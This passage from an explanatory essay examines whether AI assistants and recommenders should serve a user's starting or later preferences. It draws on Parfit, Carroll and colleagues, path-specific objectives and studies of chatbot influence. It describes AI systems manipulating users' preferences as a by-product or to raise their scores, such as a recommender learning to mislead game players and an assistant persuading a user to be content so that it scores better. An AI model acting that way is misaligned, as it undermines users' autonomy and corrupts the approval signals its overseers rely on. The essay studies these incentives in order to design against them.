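Parfit attributes such reversals to the way people discount the future. They tend to care less about events the further off they are, and the discount is steepest in the near future. In his example, someone can have a small reward in May or a larger one in June. In March they prefer to wait for June, but by the end of April, May is so close that they prefer the smaller reward. Alice's wish for fast food may be a swing of this kind, in which case her earlier and later requests express the same concerns at different distances in time. That doesn't prove the earlier view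 right. Parfit doubts the old explanation, which goes back to Plato, that we always prefer what is near because we fail to imagine the future vividly enough. But Alice foresaw the swing and said what she wanted done about it, which gives her assistant a reason to refuse the later request that it would not otherwise have had.

Derek gave no such instruction. He meant his ambition to hold even if he would be unhappy, which goes part of the way towards an instruction, but he never asked anyone to keep him at his desk over his own protests. If a system treats him as it treats Alice, it infers a commitment that he didn't make.

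A second reason for siding with the starting self is that the later one may be a product of influence. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow", so that what people choose is not always independent evidence of what is good for them. This is a serious objection to relying on Bob's later enthusiasm, but a much weaker one to listening to Derek. A system that manipulates people to score well has an incentive to produce approval, so their approval is suspect. Derek's assistant gained nothing from his dislike of poetry, which appeared despite all the encouragement. Another influence, such as a friend who sneers at poets, could still have produced it, but the usual reason for suspicion is missing.

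The philosophical case for the starting self draws on Parfit's present-aim theory, which says that I have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil my present desires, leaving aside any that are irrational. Parfit defends it against the self-interest theory, one version of which requires me to give equal weight to all my present and future desires. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Under that version, he must avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his conservative older self, unless an impartial weighing of his present and future desires favours signing. He has to give what he now thinks worthless the same weight as what he now thinks worthwhile, which Parfit considers "clearly irrational" and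 perhaps impossible.

If that is right, ambitious Derek need not give his future outlook the same weight as his present one. But the argument covers only desires that rest on values or ideals, and Derek's future under the system also includes unhappiness. Parfit holds that on every plausible theory of self-interest, enjoyment and the avoidance of suffering are at least part of what makes a life go better. He also allows for a version of the present-aim theory on which people should care equally about all parts of their lives, so far as they care about their own interests. Nagel's young man may disregard his older self's opinions with a clear conscience and still have reason not to make that older self miserable.

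Anyone who wants to use the present-aim theory to defend starting-preference scoring faces a larger problem, because which desires count as present changes over time. At the first step, the theory favours Derek's ambition. At the second, that ambition is a past desire, and he now dislikes being a poet.

In Parfit's original example, a man wanted above all to be a poet from the age of 7 to 24. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. Now he is older and has no desire to write poems, although he thinks poetry as worthwhile as ever. Someone who gives equal weight to all the desires of a lifetime would have to say that his old desire still gives him a strong reason to write poems, since he had it for so many years. Parfit remarks that most of us would find this hard to believe.

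Carroll and colleagues changed Parfit's story so that the poet suffers, rather than merely losing interest, and a machine urges him on. Both changes make it harder to justify holding him to his old ambition. Parfit used his poet to cast doubt on giving any weight to past desires, but after the first step, a starting-preference objective gives weight only to past desires. The present-aim theory fits better with Schmidhuber's scheme for self-modifying programs, in which the program uses its current reward function at each decision.

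Parfit also notes that we hold some desires only on the condition that they last. If I want to swim tonight when the moon rises, I may want this only if I still feel like swimming then. Other desires are unconditional, as when a man meets a stranger on a train and comes to hope that her life's ambitions succeed, whether or not he still cares next week. According to Parfit, conditional desires are common where we expect satisfaction from having the desire fulfilled, since we would get none once the desire has gone.

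Two of Pettigrew's examples suggest that a later self's complaint counts for less when the earlier preference was meant to apply even after it faded. Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't then. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities, although he expects that by the time he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. An assistant that enrols Erik has surely misunderstood him, because he wants the trip only if he will still enjoy such things when he takes it. Fernando's wish to help strangers may still apply after he stops feeling it, so there is a real argument for holding him to the agreement.

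The starting-preference objective treats Erik's wish and Fernando's alike. Because R_θ0 scores only states of the world and actions, it can't represent the condition "if I still want this at the time", so it counts every starting preference as unconditional. This is a fault even if the later self has no standing, because the objective misstates what many starting selves want. Designers could partly fix this by including outward signs of the later preference, such as what Erik says about theme parks at eighty-nine, in the state of the world. The score would then depend on those signs, which would give the system a reason to influence them.

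### Choices that neither self can settle

Both cases assume that one self or the other, or some mixture of them, can give a proper answer. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, doubts this for big decisions. She compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. In small decisions, such as which of several identical boxes to take from a shelf, the person has no reason to prefer one option over another. Big decisions transform the person who makes them. The person makes them in full awareness, cannot reverse them, and is still affected afterwards by the option not taken.

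Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had. Eventually he had a child, became boring in the way he had predicted, and was happy. She calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. New Person approves of having the preferences that Old Person did not want. She answers the question of whether he chose rightly with further questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

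The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related doubt about what we can know before we choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* explains that some experiences, such as falling in love, both teach us what something is like, which we could not have known beforehand, and change what we care about. In a passage Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul claims that someone who has never had a child can't rationally decide to have one by imagining what it would be like and assigning values to the outcomes on that basis. She does not deny that people can ever make this decision rationally.

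Pettigrew uses the weighted average to settle whose values should count. He answers Paul's point about ignorance by saying that we can treat our future values as one more uncertain fact. Someone who does not know how much they would enjoy being a parent can still think some answers more likely than others, partly from watching friends become parents. Pettigrew has spent years wondering whether to adopt, and he describes reasoning this way himself. Paul objects that a choice based on evidence about other people is not authentically one's own.

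An AI assistant changes this dispute because it might predict Derek's dislike of the writing life better than he could. Ullmann-Margalit observes that marriage is rare in any one life but common across a population, so institutions can take a different view of it from the couple. An assistant with many users would be in a similar position, since it might have records of thousands of people who gave up their jobs to write. Its prediction would relieve Derek's ignorance but do little for his authorship of the choice, and the assistant still would not know whose verdict to follow. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every preference state and how each arises, and they find that the selves still disagree.

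Leaving the person alone, which seems to be the neutral option in their examples, is only partly neutral. Rushton notes that a person who decides in their early twenties never to risk a transformative experience will also be someone different by middle age. If the assistant says nothing, Derek will still become a later self, who may regret that he never tried.

### The same numbers with a different story

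Carroll and colleagues argue that looking more closely at the scores can't, in general, settle these cases. Their example is Diana, who has an AI personal trainer and whose case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Once energised, Diana wants nudges to exercise even at times when she will be tired, though she knows she won't want them then. Energised Diana may seem to be her "higher self", which would suggest that the trainer should go ahead.

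Suppose that this is correct, and that it is also correct to leave Bob alone. Now imagine an environment that begins at random with either Bob's situation or Diana's. The states, the actions, the scores and the effects of actions on preferences are the same in both. A rule that uses only these inputs has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. This holds for starting-preference scoring, real-time scoring and any other formula limited to these inputs.

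The argument depends on accepting both intuitions. Someone who thinks the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left on the couch can consistently apply starting-preference scoring to both cases, and Carroll and colleagues concede that nudging her risks being paternalistic. Derek's scores could also describe a man who wants above all to stop drinking, stops with his assistant's help, and finds sobriety wretched. His starting self scores each sober day +1 and his later self scores it −10. Many people who want the assistant to let Derek give up poetry would want it to keep this man sober, at least for the first few months. A later self's frustration, however intense, is therefore not enough to show that a system has done wrong.

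One reply is that the descriptions are incomplete, and that if Bob came to his beliefs through misleading videos while Diana merely got off the couch, the model should include that difference. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle that with a perfect record of everything morally relevant, two cases that call for different treatment would no longer look the same. But they doubt that anyone could collect such a record, especially in the form of rewards, because people report their scores while tired, misled or in a bad mood. For a narrow product, designers can study the likely cases and pick an objective by hand. They can't do this for a social media recommender, because whatever it shows will nudge people towards or away from some hobby, holiday or political party, and one general rule has to cover all of these cases.

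### When a change of mind is learning

Some apparent changes of preference may only be discoveries about preferences the person already had. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish and never orders it again has learned something about their tastes, which may not have changed. If later selves generally differ from starting selves in this way, they are better informed about what the starting self wanted and don't hold a rival point of view.

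*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an AI system could infer the preferences of someone who is still discovering them. One example is someone who tries many film genres before deciding that they like thrillers best. In the model, a learner acts repeatedly and receives rewards from a true reward function, R*, which is fixed but which the learner does not know at first. A predictor, representing the AI system, sees the actions but not the rewards and tries to infer R*.

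What the predictor can recover depends on how the person learns. A learner's regret is the gap between what they have earned and what they would have earned by always taking the best action. For a "no-regret" learner, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The predictor can find good actions for this kind of learner simply by guessing that their most recent action is best. In the simplest setting, if the learner's regret after T steps is at most f(T), somebody acting on these guesses falls short of the best possible total by at most 1 + f(T).

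Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no prediction method can recover the whole of R* from every no-regret learner. For any method, there is some no-regret learner on whom its total error grows in proportion to T, so its estimates never settle on the truth. Intuitively, someone who has found the best option and sticks to it gives no further evidence of how much worse the others are.

The second kind of learner never stops making mistakes. It picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is its current estimate of that action's reward and β measures how reliably it picks what it thinks best. Over time it picks bad actions rarely, and worse ones more rarely still, so averaging how often each action has occurred gives good estimates of the rewards once their sum is fixed.

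For the film-watcher, freezing the preferences at the start would be a mistake by anyone's standard, because the system would keep basing its recommendations on guesses the person has since corrected. Carroll and colleagues likewise think it strange to call it a change of reward function when someone's view of what the system should do has changed only because their beliefs about the world have changed. One remedy they mention is to score events as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so that the system can't gain by deceiving them. Somebody then has to decide which beliefs are correct, which is easier for the ingredients of a meal than for the merits of a political party.

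A starting self who expects to learn may already agree with the later self. Parfit argues that if I can predict a particular change of mind, and believe that my later view will be better justified, then "I have in effect already changed my mind." The film-watcher's position is slightly different, because they can't yet say which genre they will come to prefer. At the outset they want something like "whichever I turn out to enjoy", so a system that froze their early ratings would have recorded the wrong preference.

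Derek's case is harder to explain this way. If he wanted to be a poet because he thought he would enjoy it, then his later dislike corrects an error, and the assistant should let him stop. But in the example, he wanted to be a poet even if it did not make him happy. He had already allowed for unhappiness, so finding that he is unhappy does not correct an error unless he had badly underestimated how unhappy he would be.

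The 2026 results also limit what a system could do with his later complaint. To weigh it against his ambition, the system needs to know the size of k, which it may not be able to infer from the choices of a no-regret learner. It can learn more from the choices of the error-prone learner, but these depend only on β multiplied by the reward, so doubling every reward and halving β would leave them unchanged. If later Derek is more careless or tired than ambitious Derek, his behaviour can make his dislike look weaker than it is.

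Above all, the model assumes that R* stays fixed, and the record of someone's actions may not show whether it did. A man might skip conspiracy videos at first and watch little else a year later. He may have discovered a taste he always had, or the recommender may have given him a new one, and his viewing history could be the same in either case. A predictor that assumes a fixed R* will treat his later choices as the better evidence and infer that he had wanted conspiracy videos from the beginning.

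## Preferences that change although nothing rewards the change

A recommender can give someone a new taste, or destroy their trust, even when nothing rewards it for doing so. Carroll and colleagues isolate this possibility in a clickbait example. At each step, a recommender shows a user either ordinary news or clickbait. In a normal frame of mind, the user scores clickbait higher. But clickbait leaves them disillusioned about the quality of the recommendations, so they get less out of the service afterward. The model has only one state of the world, so nothing a disillusioned user does can alter events.

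With only one world state, the starting-preference score depends only on what the system shows. Clickbait scores higher than news at every step, so the best policy is to show only clickbait. The total score would be the same if the user had kept their trust. The system therefore has no control incentive over the user's state of mind, and the user's disillusionment is a by-product of showing clickbait.

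Suppose the normal user scores clickbait 3 and news 2, the disillusioned user scores them −1 and 1, and one step of clickbait disillusions the user permanently. Over ten steps, constant clickbait earns 30 by the starting preferences and constant news earns 20. In real time, with each step scored by the user's preferences at that step, constant clickbait earns 3 − 9 = −6. The best real-time plan is nine steps of news and then one of clickbait, for 18 + 3 = 21. Carroll and colleagues also find that a real-time planner with a long enough horizon saves clickbait for the last step, and they report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Under starting-preference scoring, a longer horizon doesn't help, because the score leaves out the effect of lost trust.

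The example assumes that the normal user really scores clickbait higher. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing techniques may infer such a preference merely because people click. If asked in advance, a user might well have said that they didn't want clickbait, and a system that recorded this answer would have avoided it. Part of the harm would then come from a mistake about the starting preferences. The example also assumes a single world state, whereas real users who lose trust often leave. If the starting self scored later visits highly, the system would have a reason to preserve that trust, so the path through behaviour, which led Charlie's assistant to frighten him, would protect the user here.

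Unlike the disillusioned user, a user whose mild interest in sailing became an obsession may have no complaint, and may rate the recommender more highly every month. Their starting self might have been dismayed to learn of the change, but R_θ0 scores events and cannot account for dismay about becoming a different person. In such a case, neither the system's score nor the user's later opinion gives any sign of the change.

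### Hard to score and easy to manipulate

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate action on it). A person's political beliefs may be an example. Something can be subtle even when everyone agrees on what would be good. A reward for leaving the reward function alone may be unenforceable, since an altered function might no longer penalize the alteration. Rewarding a trading system for moving a market price may be illegal. People also sometimes leave a consideration out to keep roles separate, as when they ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

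Removing a control incentive guards only against deliberate action, so safety also depends on stability, or how well something resists accidental change. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a puzzle box, which opens easily with the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. Similarly, making users type out a full command before a program deletes their files makes accidental deletions rare but doesn't stop a malicious user. Their method suits parts of the world that, like those files, are protected against accidents but not against attack.

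The case for ignoring later preferences therefore rests on an empirical claim about people, that a system with no incentive to change their preferences will seldom change them for the worse. But if nobody can rank a person's possible preferences, which is one of the reasons for calling them delicate, nobody can say which side effects on them are bad. Researchers can instead measure how far preferences move, but a large change may be harmless, as the sailing enthusiast's perhaps was.

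### Scoring an action as if preferences had taken a default course

To apply a path-specific objective, the designer divides the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and the rest, S. To score an action a, the system then does the following:

1. It takes a default action, ā, and assumes some policy, π, for its later decisions.
2. It works out the course that Z would follow after the default action, written Z_ā.
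3. It calculates the total reward, U, that would follow if a had its usual effects on S while Z kept to that course.

Apart from a constant that makes no difference to the choice, the score is

U(π, a, with Z set to Z_ā).

The actual effect of a on Z does not change this number. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default course of Z. The most principled is to simulate what would happen to Z under a policy the designers trust. If they can't simulate the whole system, they can use a rule for how Z tends to develop, or assume that Z stays as it is. The estimate must not depend on the system's own action, even indirectly, or the system will again have an incentive to influence Z. If the designers instead use the course Z actually takes, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

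The version that holds preferences at their starting value takes Z to be the person's preference state, with θ0 as its default at every step. If preferences affect the total only by supplying the reward function, this substitution turns the real-time sum into Σₜ R_θ0(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the starting-preference objective. If they also affect what the person does, the full path-specific version goes further and scores the events that would follow if the person kept acting on their starting preferences.

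In the clickbait example the two versions coincide, and both serve clickbait throughout. Carroll and colleagues also consider a more realistic default, which scores each step by the preferences the user would have had without the system's influence. That user would have stayed trusting, so clickbait is again the best choice at every step.

### An agent that does not push

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two small simulations, one of which was the race to the ice cream. In that race, a standard agent barges a person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10 points, while the path-specific agent takes the long way and earns 1. The researchers also defined a corrected score, which deducts 11 points for barging, to represent what the designers care about. By that score, the standard agent earns −1 and the path-specific agent still earns 1.

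They then gave the path-specific agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. It occasionally knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way. It averaged 1.43 in ordinary reward and 0.9 on the corrected score. An agent that acted at random equally often but never took the short way would have had a lower corrected score.

The agent can adapt like this because it notes where the person is before each decision and treats that position as fixed while deciding. If it had used the person's starting position for the whole episode, it would have kept treating the path as blocked after the person had gone. A system scored by θ0 similarly holds its user's starting preferences fixed throughout, so it has no reason to take advantage of a change in them but also doesn't adjust to one.

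The method handles the ice-cream problem easily because barging helps the agent only by removing the person. Once the agent gains nothing from the person's absence, it will put them in the river only by accident. In the other simulation, useful and harmful actions are not so clearly separated.

### A recommender that still changes its users

For their second test, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each type of user has a probability of clicking on each type of article, and these probabilities represent the users' preferences. Users who click become more loyal, so they visit more often. By assumption, users also become slightly more interested in whatever type of article the system shows them.

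The recommenders were small neural networks that learned from clicks over 2,000 steps in 20 environments. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful ones. This competition can create an incentive to manipulate users, because a network that has made its users more predictable will do well in it. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, reasoning that a recommender may win loyalty with good service. They therefore scored the competition as if preferences had followed a default course, and tried all three ways of estimating that course, including one that held preferences at their starting values.

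In a repeat of the experiment with 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift of preferences away from their starting point, and simulating a trusted policy did slightly better than the other two. The recommendations stayed about as accurate as before, and loyalty changed about as fast. Training time increased by less than 15%.

None of the versions stopped the drift. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they repeatedly showed people their favourite topics. An earlier remedy, which kept moving the networks between environments, slowed both learning and drift at first. But it also made the networks more accurate in the long run, so they ended up causing more drift.

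The simulation has a built-in rule that exposure increases interest, so it can't show that real users change this way. It does show that, if they do, removing the incentive prevents only part of the change, and a recommender can cause more of the remaining change by getting better at recommending. The simulated users would also have no reason to complain, because they end up more interested in what they are shown.

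### By-products with a direction

Preference changes that arise as by-products can add up in one direction instead of cancelling out, because the events that score highly by a person's starting preferences may also be the events that change the person in that direction. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content, given their present view of the world, would also radicalise them.

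A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example that can illustrate both the value and the limit of indifference. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves as soon as one fails to interest them. They click on a cat post with a probability of 50% and on a panda post with a probability of 40%, but clicking on one panda post makes them so fond of pandas that they will click on every later one. Five cat posts get an average of 0.5 + 0.25 + … ≈ 0.97 clicks, while five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, so a system that maximises actual clicks shows pandas. If the user's opinions stayed as they were at the start, panda posts would get an average of only 0.4 + 0.16 + … ≈ 0.66 clicks. A system scored by those original opinions therefore shows cats, and the user's opinion of pandas doesn't change.

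Suppose instead that the user's original probability of clicking on a panda post is 60%. By their original opinions, five panda posts are worth about 1.38 clicks, more than the cat posts. The indifferent system then shows pandas because the user already likes them, and six users in ten become devotees. Indifference protected the user only while they liked other content more than the content that would change them.

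The size of this effect depends on how strongly an item's starting-preference score correlates with its push on later preferences, and on how many items the system searches. Suppose the score and the push follow a joint normal distribution across the available items, with correlation ρ. If the system picks an item whose score is z standard deviations above average, the expected push is ρz standard deviations above average, so there is no effect when ρ is zero. The best of ten items typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. With ρ = 0.3, searching a thousand items instead of ten raises the expected push from about 0.5 to nearly 1 standard deviation above average, although the system does not select for it.

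Armstrong and Gorman describe a different problem with correlation, which can bring manipulation back even after a designer has frozen the preferences. In their example, a mobile game is designed to get a new player to buy an expensive weapon. It can match the player against a strong opponent who uses either an ordinary longsword or a spectacular, costlier mace that is no better in play. Losing to the mace convinces the player that it is the better weapon. To remove the incentive to create this illusion, the designers score each match by what the player would have bought if the player's original opinion of the weapons had not changed.

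But watching the mace in use also teaches the player how to fight with one. In the data, the players who know how to use the mace are exactly those who overrate it. The system has to predict what a player who knows how to use the mace but doesn't overrate it would buy, and two explanations fit the data. If opinions drive purchases, the player would buy the cheaper longsword, and the freeze works. If knowledge drives purchases, the player would still buy the mace. A system that has learned the second explanation will keep choosing the mace-wielding opponent, as it would without the freeze.

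More data may help, but it can also add unusual cases. For example, the rare player who learns to use the mace without overrating it might be an artist who buys it for its looks, and the system would then base its treatment of everyone on that artist. In the comments, the researchers who had proposed the freeze agreed that a variable without a control incentive may still change as a side effect. They had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make that distinction clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

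### What happens to things the objective leaves out

Strong optimisation can also harm things left out of the objective, because it uses up what they depend on. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only J of them (J < L). The person benefits from more of any attribute, but limited resources constrain them all, and each attribute has a minimum.

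Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that counts, so the state would not be final.

One example is a recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total value of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the recommender raises each of those to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for the other two, so the total is about 14.1. In a simulation, total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

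Reaching the minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify exactly when the loss can exceed any limit. For every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The minimum of at least one omitted attribute must also be low enough. Three assumptions together are sufficient for compactness:

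- The value of a further gain in each attribute, relative to its cost in resources, never rises and eventually approaches zero.
- Both total value and total resource use are sums of separate contributions from each attribute.
- The resource cost of raising an attribute never falls below some fixed positive rate.

Starting-preference scoring always omits the later self's contentment, because R_θ0 cannot include it. It is less certain that the theorems apply. They require competition for resources, which is plausible for a recommender, since an hour spent on sailing videos is unavailable for the user's other interests. It is less plausible for an assistant that makes someone happier by helping them get fit. The theorems also require a machine that can keep optimising, and a system with only two possible actions soon runs out of improvements. Finally, somebody has to decide outside the model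 whether the later self's unhappiness counts as a loss, because the model gives the person only one fixed set of values.

### How stable are people?

Such changes may be less worrying when the preferences are already stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and independently while different influences pull them in many directions. They consider stability a reasonable assumption for things that already withstand competing pressures. Someone's politics have usually survived years of advertising, newspapers and relatives, so a recommender that isn't rewarded for changing them may add little. But stability is hard to prove. Although one example is enough to show that something is unstable, showing that it is stable would require testing every ordinary influence, and the answer would still be a matter of degree.

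Experiments with chatbots offer some evidence, once ordinary conversations are separated from attempts to persuade. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tests ordinary conversations by measuring people's views on policy proposals before and after they talk to a model whose only instruction is not to reveal its name or maker. A control group chats about travel. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compares both kinds of conversation in one experiment, on an 11-point scale from "not far enough" to "too far". Models told to push people towards one end or the other moved opinions by 0.96 and 0.38 points relative to a control group. A model with no assigned direction moved them by 0.37 points, towards "not far enough".

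In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied values rather than opinions. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner doesn't want to live. Before writing one of their answers, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people reason without recommending a decision or promoting any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed summary that the same models had helped produce.

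Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model then gave more weight to personal interests relative to their ties to others, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. By the next task, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference was close to zero. This fits the view that people's values are stable. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a person's broader ranking of values changes only slowly, over years. But they also describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats designed to change moral judgements had effects for two weeks, while neutral chats had none.

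All three companies' models shifted people's values in nearly the same direction, which is harder to reconcile with the argument from competing influences. Influences cancel out only if they differ, and someone who switches between these chatbots may be getting similar influences from each. Even a shift that fades within minutes can affect a decision made in those minutes.

The best evidence of a longer-lasting change comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Working with OpenAI, the researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, the 981 people in the final sample said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal matters and, separately, whether they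 would choose to talk to a human about them.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Nobody had asked the chatbot to win people over. The open-ended group, whose use was closest to everyday life, moved almost as far towards AI as the group with personal topics, though its decline in choosing humans did not differ significantly from the non-personal group's. Participants said whom they would choose, but the study did not record whom they turned to. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled did not reach the final sample, many because they missed daily tasks or surveys.

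People preferred AI more at the end if the chatbot had more often validated their feelings, expressed affection or shown empathy. This is only a correlation, since people who were already warming to the chatbot may have prompted it to respond more warmly. But it is what one would expect if the replies people value at the time also shift their preferences toward talking to AI as a by-product.

Some of the change may be learning, and a person who learns that a service is better than they thought has not obviously lost anything. In Shi and colleagues' laboratory experiments, people who spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, including those who had asked for a human. Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger.

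The chatbots in these studies were commercial products whose training may have rewarded warmth or approval, so the shift towards AI could be partly the result of an incentive. The studies therefore test how easily people change, not what a system scored by their starting preferences would do to them. Users' satisfaction also would not show that the shift was harmless, because someone can be very satisfied with the conversations and still feel that they need the chatbot and be distressed when parted from it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which describes the same 28-day trial, measured this emotional dependence separately.

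## Adding the later self's satisfaction to the objective

The most direct way to restore concern for the later self is to add that self's satisfaction to the system's score. A designer keeps the starting-preference objective and gives it a second part, a satisfaction term:

starting self's score + λ × later self's score.

The weight λ is zero or more. When λ is 0, the sum is just the starting-preference objective, and when λ is 1, a point from the later self counts as much as a point from the starting self. Dividing the sum by 1 + λ gives a weighted average of the kind Pettigrew proposes, with a weight of λ/(1 + λ) on the later self, and doesn't change which plan scores highest.

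A small weight λ on the later self's satisfaction seems useful because it would lower the score of a plan that left the person wretched, while the starting preferences would still mostly determine the score. Whether it improves the system's choices depends on which other plans the system can find.

### Five plans for Derek

In an invented extension of Derek's case, his assistant chooses among five plans. Plan A leaves him alone. Plan B keeps him at poetry full time, and he becomes disillusioned. Plan C also keeps him at poetry, but the assistant spends part of the time persuading him to be content with it. Plan D has him write part time, which doesn't change his outlook. Plan E combines poetry with wide study, which broadens his outlook. Each row of the table shows the scores that four possible Dereks would give one period of a plan, including any Dereks the plan wouldn't produce.

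| Plan | Starting self | Disillusioned self | Contented self | Broadened self | Who Derek becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave him alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Starting self |
| B: full-time poetry | 10 | −10 | 12 | −2 | Disillusioned self |
| C: poetry plus persuasion to be content | 8 | −8 | 10 | −3 | Contented self |
| D: part-time poetry | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Starting self |
| E: poetry with wide study | 7 | 2 | 6 | 8 | Broadened self |

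The objective uses two numbers from each row, the starting self's score and the score from whichever self the plan produces. Ignoring the short time Derek takes to change, the totals per period are:

| Plan | Total | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 − 10λ | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 8 + 10λ | 8 | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| D | 6 + 6λ | 6 | 6.6 | 9 | 12 |
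| E | 7 + 8λ | 7 | 7.8 | 11 | 15 |

With λ at zero, the system picks B and Derek is miserable. It picks C for any λ above 0.1, because 8 + 10λ then exceeds 10 − 10λ. It never picks D or E, because C beats both on the starting score and on the later score, yet all four Dereks would rather have D or E than be left alone.

Plan C is also odd because the two selves whose scores make up its total would both prefer plan B. The starting self gives B 10 and C 8, and the contented self gives B 12 and C 10, since persuasion takes time away from poetry. The system accepts this loss because, without persuasion, the later score would come from a man who rates his life at −10 instead of from the contented self.

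A more cautious designer might penalise frustration without rewarding contentment. Suppose the system loses μ points for every point by which the later self's score falls below zero. Plan B is worth 10 − 10μ. The other plans leave nobody frustrated, so they keep their starting scores of 0, 8, 6 and 7. Once μ exceeds 0.2, plan C scores highest again. The system still gains from talking Derek out of being unhappy, though no longer from making him delighted.

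This version can also reward a bleaker outcome. Suppose a sixth plan lowers the starting score by only half a point but leaves Derek numb, so that he rates his days at exactly zero. It scores 9.5, which beats C at any μ and beats B once μ passes 0.05. The penalty on frustration falls to zero when a person stops complaining, even if their life is no better.

The satisfaction term can still help when a system has little influence over the person's later judgment. If the system couldn't persuade Derek, plan C would be unavailable, and any λ above about 0.17 would select E, the plan with wide study. A frustration penalty with μ above 0.3 would do the same. When a system has few ways of affecting what someone thinks of their life, their later verdict is good evidence, and adding it improves the choice. The problem arises when a system is capable enough to find plan C, and designers can exclude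 that plan only if they can recognise it.

Someone could also defend plan C, since Derek wanted to be a poet, he is one, and he is happy. People do ask for help coming to terms with a life they have chosen, and a good therapist might provide it. The persuasion is hard to object to if it consists of honest advice about how other writers cope with bad days, but most people would object strongly if it consists of cutting him off from friends who doubt him. The table would look the same in either case. *Constructive Alignment* argues more generally that satisfying people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

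### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable. The book is about what he called adaptive preferences, which Carroll and colleagues describe as preference changes that happen to a person unintentionally. The fox is no longer frustrated, but few people would say its problem has been solved.

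Contented Derek's approval, like the fox's, has adjusted to his circumstances, so it is weaker evidence of whether they are good for him. Nobody planned the fox's change of mind, but the system chose plan C because it would make Derek's approval adjust. The better the system is at producing that adjustment, the weaker the evidence his approval provides. Ruan raises this worry about wants that an AI system helps to create.

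A test from the debate about "nudges", small changes to how institutions present choices, has the same problem. Carroll and colleagues report that L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Pettigrew replied that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing people's judgement, and asked that they agree to the nudge both before and after it. But when the alternative is leaving Derek alone, plan C also passes this stricter test, because the starting self prefers it by 8 points and the contented self by 10. The disillusioned and broadened selves object, but neither will exist if the system carries out plan C.

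### Looking for the right weight

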